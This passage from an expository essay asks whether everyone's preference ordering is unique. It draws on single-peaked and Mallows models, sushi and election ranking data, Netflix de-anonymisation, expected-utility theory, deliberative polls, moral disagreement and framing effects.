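Preferences often follow a pattern that rules out most rankings. Suppose five towns lie along a railway line and everyone wants a new hospital as close to home as possible. Each person has a favourite site and likes other sites less the further they are from it in either direction. Such a ranking is *single-peaked*. *Map of Elections* (2024) defines this as a ranking in which a person's top options, however many are counted, form an unbroken stretch of the line.

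We can count these rankings by starting from the bottom. The worst option must be at one end of the line, because otherwise the rest would not form an unbroken stretch, so there are two possibilities. Once we remove it, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, which again gives two possibilities, and so on until only the favourite is left. With n options, we choose between two ends n − 1 times, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) gives the same figure. Five towns have 16 single-peaked rankings out of 120 possible rankings, and thirteen towns have 4,096 out of 6.2 billion.

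This count assumes that we know the line in advance. Any single ranking is single-peaked on 2ⁿ⁻¹ different lines, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out, so a line limits people's rankings only if it is the same for everyone.

Real groups seldom meet this condition exactly. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) tested 379 sets of rankings with ties from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found that none could be single-peaked, however the ties were broken. This isn't surprising, because one eccentric voter among thousands is enough to violate the condition.

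The less restrictive *Mallows model* starts from a common ranking and allows every other ranking, but makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses. *Ranking Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the example of a recommendation system, where the common ranking reflects the quality of the items and each user's ranking is a variation on it. In the usual form, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it reverses and φ is a number between 0 and 1. All rankings are equally likely when φ is 1, and the common ranking becomes nearly certain for each person as φ approaches 0.

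Take three options with the common ranking A, B, C, and let φ be 1/2, so that each further reversal halves the probability:

| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 19% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 19% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 10% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 10% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 5% |

Two people match if both have the first ranking, or both have the second, and so on. Squaring each ranking's probability and adding the squares gives a 24 per cent chance of a match, compared with 17 per cent if all six rankings were equally likely. With ten options the chance is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 3.6 million if all rankings were equally likely. Each option after the tenth divides the chance of a match by about three.

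We can now ask how many options it takes, under each model, before the expected number of matching pairs among 8.3 billion people falls below one:

| How people's rankings are distributed | Options needed |
|---|---|
| All strict rankings equally likely | 21 |
| Mallows model with φ = 1/2 | 43 |
| All single-peaked rankings on one known line equally likely | 66 |

With structure of this kind, it takes more options to make everyone's ranking unique, but enough options still will. In the Mallows example with 43 options, the average person reverses only about 40 of the 903 pairs in the common ranking, yet we would expect less than one exact match in the world. Voters in real elections usually agree less than this. Faliszewski and colleagues rescaled φ to account for the number of candidates, so that 0 means everyone votes alike and 1 means votes are random. They found that values from 0.2 to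 0.7 captured many of the real elections in PrefLib, excluding those with nearly identical votes. The 43-option example is at about 0.09 on this scale.

### Two people with almost the same values

The LessWrong commenter suggested that people might share a formula for evaluating outcomes and differ only in its coefficients. A simple example shows how much disagreement a small difference in coefficients produces. Nadia and Otto each rank futures by a weighted sum of health and education. Nadia gives health a weight of 0.60 and education 0.40, and Otto gives them 0.61 and 0.39.

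As with pain and embarrassment, a small difference in weights is enough to make two people rank some pairs of futures in opposite orders. Otto prefers 20 extra units of health to 31 extra units of education, while Nadia prefers the education.

To find how often this happens, we can draw the difference between two futures as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with the first future's extra health pointing right and its extra education pointing up. Nadia's weights are also an arrow, 0.60 to the right and 0.40 up. She prefers the first future if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees. The line at right angles to her weights therefore separates the differences she likes from those she dislikes. Otto's line is tilted slightly from hers, and they disagree only when the difference falls in one of the two thin wedges between the lines.

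The angle between the lines equals the angle between Nadia's and Otto's weights, which is 1.1 degrees, so the two wedges together cover 2.2 of the 360 degrees. If differences between futures point evenly in all directions, Nadia and Otto disagree on 2.2/360, or about 0.6 per cent, of pairs. This is the Kendall distance we should expect between their rankings.

Ten random futures make 45 pairs, so the expected number of disagreements between Nadia and Otto is 0.27. The chance that they rank all ten identically is at least 72 per cent. With nineteen futures, we should expect about one disagreement. A thousand futures make 499,500 pairs and produce about 3,000 disagreements, although Nadia and Otto still agree on 99.4 per cent of the pairs.

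The disagreements are also mild, because Nadia and Otto rank two futures in opposite orders only if both of them find the two nearly equal. The gap between those futures is at most 2 per cent of the largest gap that either of them could see between two futures equally far apart on the paper.

The same rule works with more than two considerations, and adding considerations does not by itself make people disagree more. Suppose Nadia gave equal weight to a hundred considerations, while Otto gave half of them 10 per cent more weight than she did and the other half 10 per cent less. The angle between their weights would be 5.7 degrees, and they would disagree on about 3 per cent of pairs.

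Whether Nadia's ranking is strictly unique depends on how finely we describe the futures. Suppose that health and education each come in whole units from 0 to 100, giving 10,201 possible futures, and that everyone ranks these by a weighted sum of the two. As we gradually increase the weight on health, the ranking changes only when some whole number of units of health becomes worth exactly as much as some whole number of units of education. There are 6,087 different ratios of whole numbers from 1 to 100, so the ranking changes at 6,087 points. Including the rankings with ties at those points, there are 12,175 possible rankings. If all 8.3 billion people had preferences of this form, an average of about 680,000 would share each one.

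If health and education come in whole units, up to a million of each, there are about 600 billion different ratios between them, more than enough for everyone to have their own. If health and education vary continuously, two people whose relative weights differ even slightly will rank some pair of futures in opposite orders. Everyone's ranking would then be unique as long as no two people had exactly the same weights, even if they agreed on almost everything.

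### Real rankings of sushi

PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toshihiro Kamishima in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi from best to worst. Ten kinds can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, more than 700 for every respondent. If everyone had ranked them at random, we would expect only about three pairs of people to have the same ranking.

The answers were not random. *Signal Processing on the Permutahedron* (2021) reports that the data contain a complete majority ranking: when kinds are compared two at a time, most people preferred fatty tuna to any other kind, most preferred tuna to anything except fatty tuna, and so on down the list. But a majority can be small, and the individual rankings vary widely. *BayesMallows* (2019), which introduces software for fitting the Mallows model, prints the rankings of the first six respondents, which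 are all different. One of the six put fatty tuna first and two put it ninth.

The Kendall distances between these six people's rankings range from 0.29, for the third and fourth respondents, to 0.71, for the third and sixth. The average across all fifteen pairs is 0.50, the same as for random rankings. Six people are too few to represent the 5,000, but their answers show how much individuals can differ even when the group has a clear favourite.

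If the rankings had been single-peaked on one line, the 5,000 people could have had at most 512 different rankings. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) found no such line. The paper also tried a network instead of a line, where each person's top choices had to be connected to one another. The only network that fitted everyone linked every kind of sushi to every other, and such a network rules out no rankings.

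A single common ranking doesn't describe the data well either. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) found that the Mallows model overestimates how often people prefer one kind of sushi to another for some pairs and underestimates it for others. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) instead sorted the respondents into six groups, each with its own common ranking. Sea urchin came last in three of the groups, cucumber roll in two and sea eel in one. *BayesMallows* later obtained somewhat different groups after a software bug was fixed, so the exact boundaries are uncertain. In both analyses, people's rankings are closer to some respondents' than to others', but they still differ within each group.

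### Real ballots

Elections provide rankings from many more people. Some of the PrefLib data sets in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* contain more than 25,000 distinct votes. However, voters often leave most of the ranking blank. PrefLib's *Irish Election Data (00001)* (2013) records that 64,081 people voted in the constituency of Meath in the 2002 Irish general election, choosing among 14 candidates. Wichmann calculates in *A note on the use of preferences* that they ranked an average of only 4.65 candidates. Fourteen candidates can be ranked in 87 billion ways, but a ballot that names only one of them can be filled in just 14 ways, so short ballots are bound to repeat.

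In the 2020 primaries of Israel's Democratit party, voters could approve up to ten candidates but did not rank them. *Proportional Ranking in Primary Elections* (2022) found that 3,713 of the 4,507 ballots, or 82 per cent, were unique. The ballots that recurred most were mostly short. Of the 38 that appeared at least five times, 31 named just one candidate. People who choose the same single candidate may disagree about all the others, so identical short ballots are weak evidence of identical preferences.

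Ballots can also differ in ways that don't affect the result. Wichmann describes a Meath voter who ranked all 14 candidates. Only four of those preferences could affect the count, because the other ten candidates had already been elected or eliminated by the time their turn came. A ballot that listed the same four in the same order, followed by the other ten in any order, would have had the same effect.

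The unused preferences can still identify people. Wichmann reports a concern that publishing full rankings would make bribery possible despite the secret ballot. A vote buyer could tell each voter to put the minor candidates in a particular unusual order, then look for that order among the published ballots. The scheme works because few people would choose such an order by chance.

### Film ratings

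In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find their record in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008). Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68 per cent if the dates were accurate to within three days.

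Dates are weak evidence of taste, so the results without them are more relevant. An observer with eight ratings, six of them correct, for films outside the 500 most often rated could still identify 84 per cent of subscribers. Obscure films make subscribers easier to identify because few people have rated them.

Much of this variation comes from which films people happened to watch, so it is weaker evidence that people's tastes are unique than it looks. When Narayanan and Shmatikov compared subscribers only by which films they had rated, ignoring the scores and dates, most still had no close match. Two sisters with identical tastes would have different records if one had joined Netflix a year earlier or had a friend who kept recommending Westerns. To compare their preferences, we would need both sisters' opinions of the same films, including the ones that only one of them had seen.

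## Whether different beliefs make for different preferences

People with the same taste in films may choose differently because they have come across different films or hold different beliefs. In the fullest version of the argument that everyone's utility function is unique, differing beliefs are one cause of the differences, so we need to know whether beliefs change how people rank complete futures or only what they choose.

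### Beliefs and utilities in one formula

In Savage's theory, the probabilities in an expected utility come from a person's beliefs and the utilities from her preferences. If she gives state s a probability of p(s) and outcome x a utility of u(x), an act f that leads to the outcome f(s) in state s has an expected utility of

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum covers all the states.

We can apply this formula to MugaSofer's example of the meat eater who is mistaken about farms. Suppose Carla and Dev are choosing between pork and lentils, and neither has seen the farm the pork comes from. Both give a utility of 10 to pork from pigs that lived well, 0 to lentils and −20 to pork from pigs that suffered. Carla is 90 per cent sure that the pigs live well. For her, pork has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she buys it. Dev puts the chance at 20 per cent, which gives 0.2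 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, so he buys lentils. If they visit the farm and find the pigs suffering, Carla will switch to lentils, although her utilities haven't changed. Economists face the same ambiguity when two shoppers buy different things, since one of them may have misread the prices.

Two people can change their minds in the same way after learning the same facts and still have different utility functions, though MugaSofer took such changes of mind as evidence that people share one. Suppose Erin also gives 10 to pork from contented pigs and 0 to lentils, but only −1 to pork from pigs that suffered. She too will switch to lentils after the visit. If the shop then runs out of lentils and all three give −5 to going without dinner, Erin will eat the pork while Carla and Dev go hungry, because she ranks the pork above going without dinner and they rank it below.

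A *final preference* is a preference for something for its own sake. An *instrumental preference* is a preference for something as a means, so it depends on beliefs about what that thing leads to. A man who supports a fuel tax only because he thinks it will reduce asthma has an instrumental preference for the tax, and he will stop supporting it if he learns that it won't. Many preferences are both final and instrumental. Someone who runs for her health and because she enjoys it will still have some reason to run if she learns that running does nothing for her health.

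### The screening-off argument

Carla and Dev rank "pork for dinner" partly by what they expect, as Savage's Jones does with his convertible. A fully specified future includes how the pigs lived. If two people have the same final preferences and both take the descriptions as given, they will rank complete futures alike, even if they believe different things about the actual world.

The expected utility formula gives the same result. To evaluate a future w, we suppose that w happens, which gives it a probability of 1 and every other future a probability of 0. The expected utility is then u(w), whatever probabilities the person actually assigns. The description of the future *screens off* beliefs about which future is likely, meaning that once we have the description, those beliefs make no further difference. Carla thinks it unlikely that her pork came from suffering pigs, but she can still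 rank a future in which it did, and she ranks it where Dev does.

If this argument works, differences in people's beliefs about the world are not evidence that they order complete futures differently. The case that each person's utility function is unique then has to rest on bias, acculturation and differences in how much people care about things.

Beliefs can still help cause a final preference. A woman who grew up believing that pigs are unclean may find pork disgusting long after she has given up the belief. Her ordering then differs from other people's because of something she once believed, but a bad case of food poisoning could have had the same effect. The screening-off argument concerns only beliefs' effect on rankings through expectations.

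### Does the description settle everything?

Some beliefs are harder to separate from preferences than beliefs about farms. Consider a devout man and his atheist sister comparing a future in which their village keeps its church with one in which it doesn't. If the descriptions cover only what a camera could record, he will assume that God minds and she will assume that there is no God to mind, so their rankings will still mix preferences with beliefs. The brother cares whether God exists, so a fully specified future has to include the answer. The two can then compare keeping the church with losing it in a world without God, and they may agree. But the brother may think that a world without God is impossible. He would then have to rank futures he believes could not happen, and probably not everyone has settled preferences about those.

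Beliefs about which animals feel raise a similar problem. Two people could agree about every nerve cell in a shrimp but disagree about whether boiling it causes it pain. If we describe futures only in physical terms, they would rank a future with more shrimp farms differently because of this disagreement. If we also describe what the shrimp feel, if anything, they may agree that a future with suffering shrimp is worse than one with unfeeling shrimp, and disagree only about which of the two will happen. One of these futures may be impossible, if the physical facts determine what a shrimp feels, but nobody knows which.

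This treatment doesn't work for beliefs about what is good. Suppose Farid thinks equality is good in itself and Greta thinks it matters only for its effects. Adding to each future a statement of how good it is would put into the description the ranking we wanted to compare. Most philosophers also hold that two worlds can't differ in value alone. If so, no two futures differ only in whether equality is good in itself.

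On one view, believing that equality is good in itself is the same as having a final preference for it, so Farid and Greta have different preferences from the start. On another view, moral beliefs can be true or false like any others, and a person may want above all to bring about whatever is good. Farid and Greta could both want this and still rank the same futures differently, because they disagree about what is good. On either view, their moral disagreement makes their orderings differ, so the screening-off argument applies to beliefs about what the world is like but not to beliefs about what is valuable.

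People can also fail to understand a description they accept. A man who has always lived alone may accept every sentence about a future in which he raises four children and still have no idea what it would be like. If he ranks it low for this reason, he has made a mistake about something the description settles. The mistake affects his actual ranking but not his informed preference, which is the one he would have with full information and no errors of reasoning. Two people may therefore agree in their informed preferences and disagree in their actual ones because they make different mistakes when they imagine the futures.

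### Why choices may not separate beliefs from utilities

The expected utility formula treats probability and utility as separate quantities, but an observer sees only choices. Choices depend on the products of probability and utility, and different pairs of numbers can give the same product.

The standard example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. To find out what he thinks of her chances, we offer him bets on the result. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four ways in which her death might change what money is worth to him.

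In one example, Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success, but if she dies he will enjoy everything half as much. Suppose a colleague who barely knows her puts her chances at 2/3 and will enjoy money just as much whether she lives or dies.

| | Mr Smith | His colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she lives | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that she dies | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Utility of x dollars if she lives | x | x |
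| Utility of x dollars if she dies | x/2 | x |
| Expected utility of a bet paying a dollars if she lives and b if she dies | a/2 + b/4 | 2a/3 + b/3 |

The colleague's expected utility for any bet is 4/3 of Mr Smith's, so the two men rank all the bets in the same order. Nobody could tell them apart from any series of bets on the operation, although they differ both in their beliefs and in what they care about.

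The same thing happens whenever utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the value of a prize depends on which state occurs. If we multiply a state's probability by some factor and divide all the utilities in that state by the same factor, the products of probability and utility stay the same, and so do the person's choices. In Mr Smith's case, we can multiply the probability that his wife lives by 4/3 and the probability that she dies by 2/3, and divide the utilities to match. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and x dollars is now worth 3x/4 in both states. His choices are therefore the same as those of a man who has these probabilities and values money equally whether his wife lives or dies.

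In Baccelli's other cases, the bets are misleading in different ways:

- A devastated Mr Smith won't care about money at all if his wife dies. He never stakes anything on her death, so he seems certain that she will live.
- An ascetic Mr Smith will want to be rid of money if she dies. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.
- A cautious Mr Smith will become averse to risk if she dies, so that x dollars is then worth √x. He thinks her death has a probability of 1/2. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on some other event that has a probability of 1/10 and can occur only if she lives, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The event he seems to find more likely depends on the size of the prize.

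Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we can use the rescaling to give everyone who satisfies Savage's conditions the same probabilities, however differently they bet. We would then attribute all differences in their behaviour to utility. The rescaling doesn't change how a person ranks prizes within a single state, so choices still reveal those rankings, at least for states she doesn't treat as irrelevant.

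Comparing complete futures means comparing outcomes across states of the world, such as one in which Mrs Smith lives and one in which she dies. We can add a million to the utility of every outcome in which she dies, or subtract a million, without changing which bets her husband prefers, because the change affects the expected utility of every bet equally. So we can't tell from his bets whether he wants her to live.

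Savage replied that the outcomes should be described more fully, so that "$50" becomes "$50 and the operation has failed". The value of the outcome then no longer depends on anything outside it. A fully specified future would also include this detail. Baccelli objects that Savage's method also requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible acts, such as a bet that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

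Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation can't separate tastes from beliefs when utility is state-dependent. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, showed how to separate them if people can also rank combinations of a prize and a state. In their example, a football fan can say whether he would rather watch a game in the stadium in the rain or at home in sunshine, even though he can't choose the weather. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, similarly ask what a person would prefer if she had a given set of probabilities, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with her answers.

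Some real choices come close to these comparisons. Karni and Schmeidler mention travellers who cancel a flight in bad weather and go by land, which changes their chances of survival. If Mr Smith could pay for a better surgeon, his choice would show whether he wanted his wife to live. But for events that people can't influence, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that choices don't reveal. To compare two people's orderings of complete futures, we would have to ask them hypothetical questions and trust their answers.

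### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Two people can also agree on an act while disagreeing about all its possible outcomes. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either could back down.

| Outcome | Utility for the first man | Utility for the second man |
|---|---|---|
| The first wins and the second dies | 1 | −5 |
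| No duel | 0 | 0 |
| The second wins and the first dies | −5 | 1 |

Each man is at least 85 per cent sure he will win. At 85 per cent, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 for each of them, so both prefer it to no duel. A man needs to be more than 5/6 sure of winning to want to fight. They can't both be right to be so confident, and if they agreed about the odds, at least one of them would back down. Gilboa and colleagues call this *spurious unanimity*, a term they take from the economist Philippe Mongin, and argue that society shouldn't treat it as a reason to approve of the duel.

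The duellists rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, so their agreement to fight is no evidence that they share a utility function. They do rank centred futures alike, since each most wants to be the man who wins and least wants to be the man who dies. But people can support the same action for opposite reasons even when their own places in the future don't matter to them. Suppose two people who live elsewhere sign a petition for a bypass around an old town. One wants the town to be busy and thinks the bypass will attract visitors, and the other wants it to be quiet and thinks the bypass will keep visitors away. They would disagree about every pair of futures that differed only in how busy the town was.

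If a study showed that bypasses attract visitors, the second person would withdraw her signature and the two would no longer agree. More information can therefore produce disagreement if false beliefs had been hiding a difference in preferences, or remove it if they had only made preferences seem to differ.

### What happens when people get more information

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues tested how much facts change Americans' views on inequality and taxes. They surveyed about 4,000 people online in 2011 and 2012. They showed a random half of them where their household ranked by income, what it would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared, how growth had varied with top tax rates, and how few estates pay the estate tax.

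The share of people who called inequality a very serious problem rose by 10 percentage points, from 29 per cent in the control group, which is 36 per cent of the difference between liberals and conservatives on that question. Policy views changed much less. The average tax rate that people wanted for the richest 1 per cent rose by 0.9 percentage points from about 30 per cent, while the rates that liberals and conservatives in the control group wanted differed by 10 points.

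The estate tax was the exception, as support for raising it went from 17 to 53 per cent. In a later experiment, only 12 per cent of the control group knew what share of people who die are subject to the tax. Four dry sentences about it raised support for an increase from 21 to 32 per cent. When Kuziemko and colleagues questioned 145 people from the original study again a month later, 58 per cent of the effect remained in that group.

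The disputes over the estate tax and the income tax may each involve both facts and values. Kuziemko and colleagues found that 89 per cent of their respondents thought politicians in Washington worked to enrich themselves and their donors. When the researchers lowered people's trust in government further, by asking about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage. Someone who wants less inequality may still oppose a tax because they believe the government would waste the money. The averages don't show whether liberals and conservatives moved closer together, because both groups could have shifted by the same amount.

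Deliberative polls give people more time and information. The organisers question a representative sample, bring its members together to discuss the issues with one another and with experts, and then repeat the questions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in groups of about 13 and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part. On 26 of the proposals, the two parties' supporters started far apart, with at least 15 per cent of each group at opposite ends of the scale.

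Stanford News (2021) reported an early version of the results, in which the parties moved closer on 22 of those 26 proposals, 19 of them significantly. The research team later wrote in *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, published in Persuasion, that all 26 had depolarised significantly. The published paper defines depolarisation broadly, including cases where both parties' averages end up on the same side of the scale, even if they are no closer together.

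The new facts were probably not the main cause. According to Fishkin and colleagues, people in earlier polls who received only the information hardly changed their opinions. The voters in Dallas also got to know each other, and Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, credited the change partly to empathy. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. PolicyEd (2022), a site for students, says participants eventually went back to their old views, but the team's article in Persuasion says that a year later they voted in line with their new ones.

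Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two larger online polls, run with the technology company Meta, that covered 32 countries between them. One had 6,342 participants and concerned safety in virtual worlds, and the other had 1,529 and concerned rules for generative AI. The researchers ranked participants by their answers to each question, from most opposed to most in favour, and measured how much this order changed after the discussion. It changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group on 97 per cent of questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second. So many people changed places in the order as well as drifting towards the average together.

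Yet disagreement did not reliably shrink. The spread of opinion narrowed in the control groups, who only answered the same questions twice, but among those who deliberated it narrowed on some issues and widened on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which found more polarisation after deliberation and half less. The type of issue may matter. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises Fishkin's work as showing depolarisation on complex policy questions rather than on symbolic ones tied to identity.

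At a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, groups in which more speakers supported a proposal shifted towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. New information did not strengthen this link in the same way. These are correlations, but they suggest that hearing reasons mattered more than learning facts.

None of these experiments can measure how much disagreement would remain if everyone knew everything relevant. A weekend of briefings settles only a few of the questions a policy depends on, and people who still disagree about a tax afterwards may disagree only about its effects.

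### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

Philosophers call a moral disagreement *fundamental* if it would persist even if both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. One such disagreement would be enough to show that two people's orderings differ, because a fully specified future already includes all the non-moral facts.

The best-known possible case of a difference in attitude without a difference in belief comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. His informants told him that Hopi children sometimes kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that nobody objected. Brandt thought most white Americans would find this wrong, so he looked for a belief that would explain the difference, such as that birds felt no pain or that animals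 were compensated in an afterlife. He found none and tentatively concluded that the attitudes themselves differed.

Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that it is very hard to show that two cultures understand an act in the same way. Failing to find a relevant belief does not prove that there isn't one. This is a fair criticism of any single case, but it also makes it equally hard to prove the opposite claim, that all moral disagreement comes from factual error.

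John Doris and Alexandra Plakias gathered newer evidence in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). In one study, researchers sent employers a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over honour. Employers in the American South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but showed no more sympathy for an applicant who had stolen cars. In another study, Chinese participants were less inclined than Americans to condemn officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a riot. Doris and Plakias thought differences in factual belief were unlikely to explain all of this. But a Southerner may believe that a man who lets an insult pass will be attacked again, and an American told that framing someone would prevent a riot may not fully believe it.

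Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) doubted that the research on honour could settle the question and proposed a different case. Western participants usually judge a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful failure to act, but rural Maya villagers in one set of studies did not. This difference is harder to explain by different beliefs about the facts, because the act and the failure to act have the same consequences. Brian Leiter replied to Doris and Plakias that the best evidence was disagreement among moral philosophers. Followers of Kant and utilitarians have read the same books and argued for two centuries, with few relevant facts in dispute, and they still disagree about whether it is ever right to sacrifice one person for five.

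Someone who believes in a single moral truth can answer that the philosophers haven't finished reasoning and would converge under ideal reflection. No existing evidence rules this out. But people would need to converge on much more than morality to have the same ordering. If Carla prefers the taste of pork and Dev prefers lamb, they could agree on every fact about farming and every principle of ethics and still want different dinners.

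## Whether biases belong to a person's preferences

Carla's taste for pork and Dev's taste for lamb could survive any amount of new information, and both tastes are clearly their own. The LessWrong commenter also listed biases among the influences that make people's orderings differ, but it is less clear that biases belong in an ordering.

Here, a *bias* is a systematic influence on choice that the chooser would not count as a reason. A mother who saves her own child is not biased in this sense, because she would give "he is my son" as her reason. MugaSofer used the word more broadly. A shopper is biased if she buys mince labelled "75% lean" but buys chicken instead when the same mince is labelled "25% fat", even though she agrees that the two labels mean the same thing.

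If all her choices express preferences, she has two orderings, one with mince above chicken and one with chicken above mince. These don't match each other, let alone anyone else's. If only her unbiased choices express preferences, the label's influence isn't part of her ordering and can't make it unique.

The first half of the dilemma applies only to biases that vary with circumstances. A manager may favour tall applicants in every interview yet sincerely deny that height is a reason to hire anyone. His choices are consistent, so if we count them as preferences, they fit a single ordering, which may well differ from that of a colleague who favours deep voices. Biases like these could support the commenter's argument only if a person's preferences can include an influence he rejects.

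### A mug and five dollars

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran with students and coffee mugs. The researchers asked some students, picked at random, to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

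Suppose Hana would give the first answer as a chooser and the second as a seller. Ivo values the mug at more than $5 in both roles, and Jun values it at less than $5 in both.

| | Choosing between the mug and $5 | Owning the mug, with an offer of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | $5 | mug |
| Ivo | mug | mug |
| Jun | $5 | $5 |

Hana agrees with Jun when she chooses and with Ivo when she sells. Ivo and Jun disagree either way.

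We could try to remove Hana's inconsistency by treating "a mug I already own" and "a mug I could have" as different options, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. If Hana really is attached to things because she owns them, the distinction is correct and she has no bias. But if she thinks that owning a mug for a minute is no reason to want it more, the distinction misdescribes her.

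Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain that we can't write every circumstance into the options, because each option would then be available in only one decision and no choice would be a guide to any other. To separate the option from the circumstances, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. If a friend picks a red car for Hana, the car is still red, so its colour belongs to the option. But it is no longer "picked by Hana at noon", so that description belongs to the circumstances of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel call such circumstances *ancillary conditions*, though they are more commonly called *frames*.

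### Keeping only the choices that never flip

Bernheim and Rangel themselves propose ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. Under this rule, Hana ranks the mug above any sum less than $3.12, and ranks any sum more than $7.12 above the mug. She has no ranking of the mug against the sums in between.

This gap is different from indifference. If Hana were indifferent between the mug and $4, and between the mug and $5, transitivity would make her indifferent between $4 and $5. She isn't, since she takes the larger sum in every frame.

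The rule can never produce a circular ranking. Suppose somebody ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If we offered her all three, she would have to choose one, but each has another ranked above it, and under the rule she never chooses an option when a higher-ranked one is available.

The ranking may still fail to be transitive. Offered two dishes at a time, a diner might pick soup over salad, salad over stew, and stew over soup, but pick soup when all three are on the menu. She never takes salad when she could have soup, or stew when she could have salad, so soup ranks above salad and salad above stew. But soup and stew are unranked, because she takes stew when those are the only two options and soup when salad is also available.

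When a person chooses consistently within each frame, and every set of options can come up in every frame, we can interpret the rule as treating Hana the chooser and Hana the seller as two people and keeping only the preferences they share. If the frames make little difference, the two agree on almost everything, and the result is close to an ordinary preference ordering.

If we admit enough strange frames, the person might contradict herself about nearly everything, and little of her ranking would survive. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and let an analyst discard choices the person made while confused or manipulated. But it is often unclear which choices to discard. Suppose a man picks salad when he orders tomorrow's lunch and cake when he orders on the day. One analyst may trust the earlier choice because he wasn't tempted when he made it, and another may trust the later one because he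 can appreciate cake only when he is hungry. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices can't show which analyst is right, so they would keep both choices and leave the two lunches unranked. Their rule also doesn't remove the bias of the manager who favours tall applicants, since he favours them in every frame.

### Correcting the errors

The economist John Harsanyi, by contrast, excluded biases from a person's true preferences. He distinguished these from the preferences she shows in her behaviour, and defined them as the informed preferences she would have in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, the manager's true preferences would probably ignore height. To compare two people's true preferences, we would have to work out what each would want without errors.

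One approach, taken by Goldin and Reck in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), is to start with people whom the frame doesn't affect. The paper illustrates its methods with automatic enrolment in pension plans. Suppose 50 per cent of a company's employees join the plan when they have to sign up, and 90 per cent of similar employees stay in when the company enrols them automatically. If nobody would go against the default in both cases, 50 per cent would join either way, 10 per cent would stay out either way, and 40 per cent would follow the default. Of the 60 per cent whose choice doesn't depend on the default, five in six prefer the plan.

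Of all employees, we can say only that between 50 and 90 per cent prefer it. The other 40 per cent may be like their consistent colleagues, or they may follow the default because they have less to gain from saving. Goldin and Reck therefore hold that to recover the whole population's preferences, we need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame.

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always an underlying preference to recover. Even if it is irrational to value a mug twice as much after receiving it, it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. They make the same point about an experiment in which workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers chose unhealthy snacks more often when they made the choice in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day at which they choose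 is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but this doesn't establish whether the Mars bar or the apple was the mistake.

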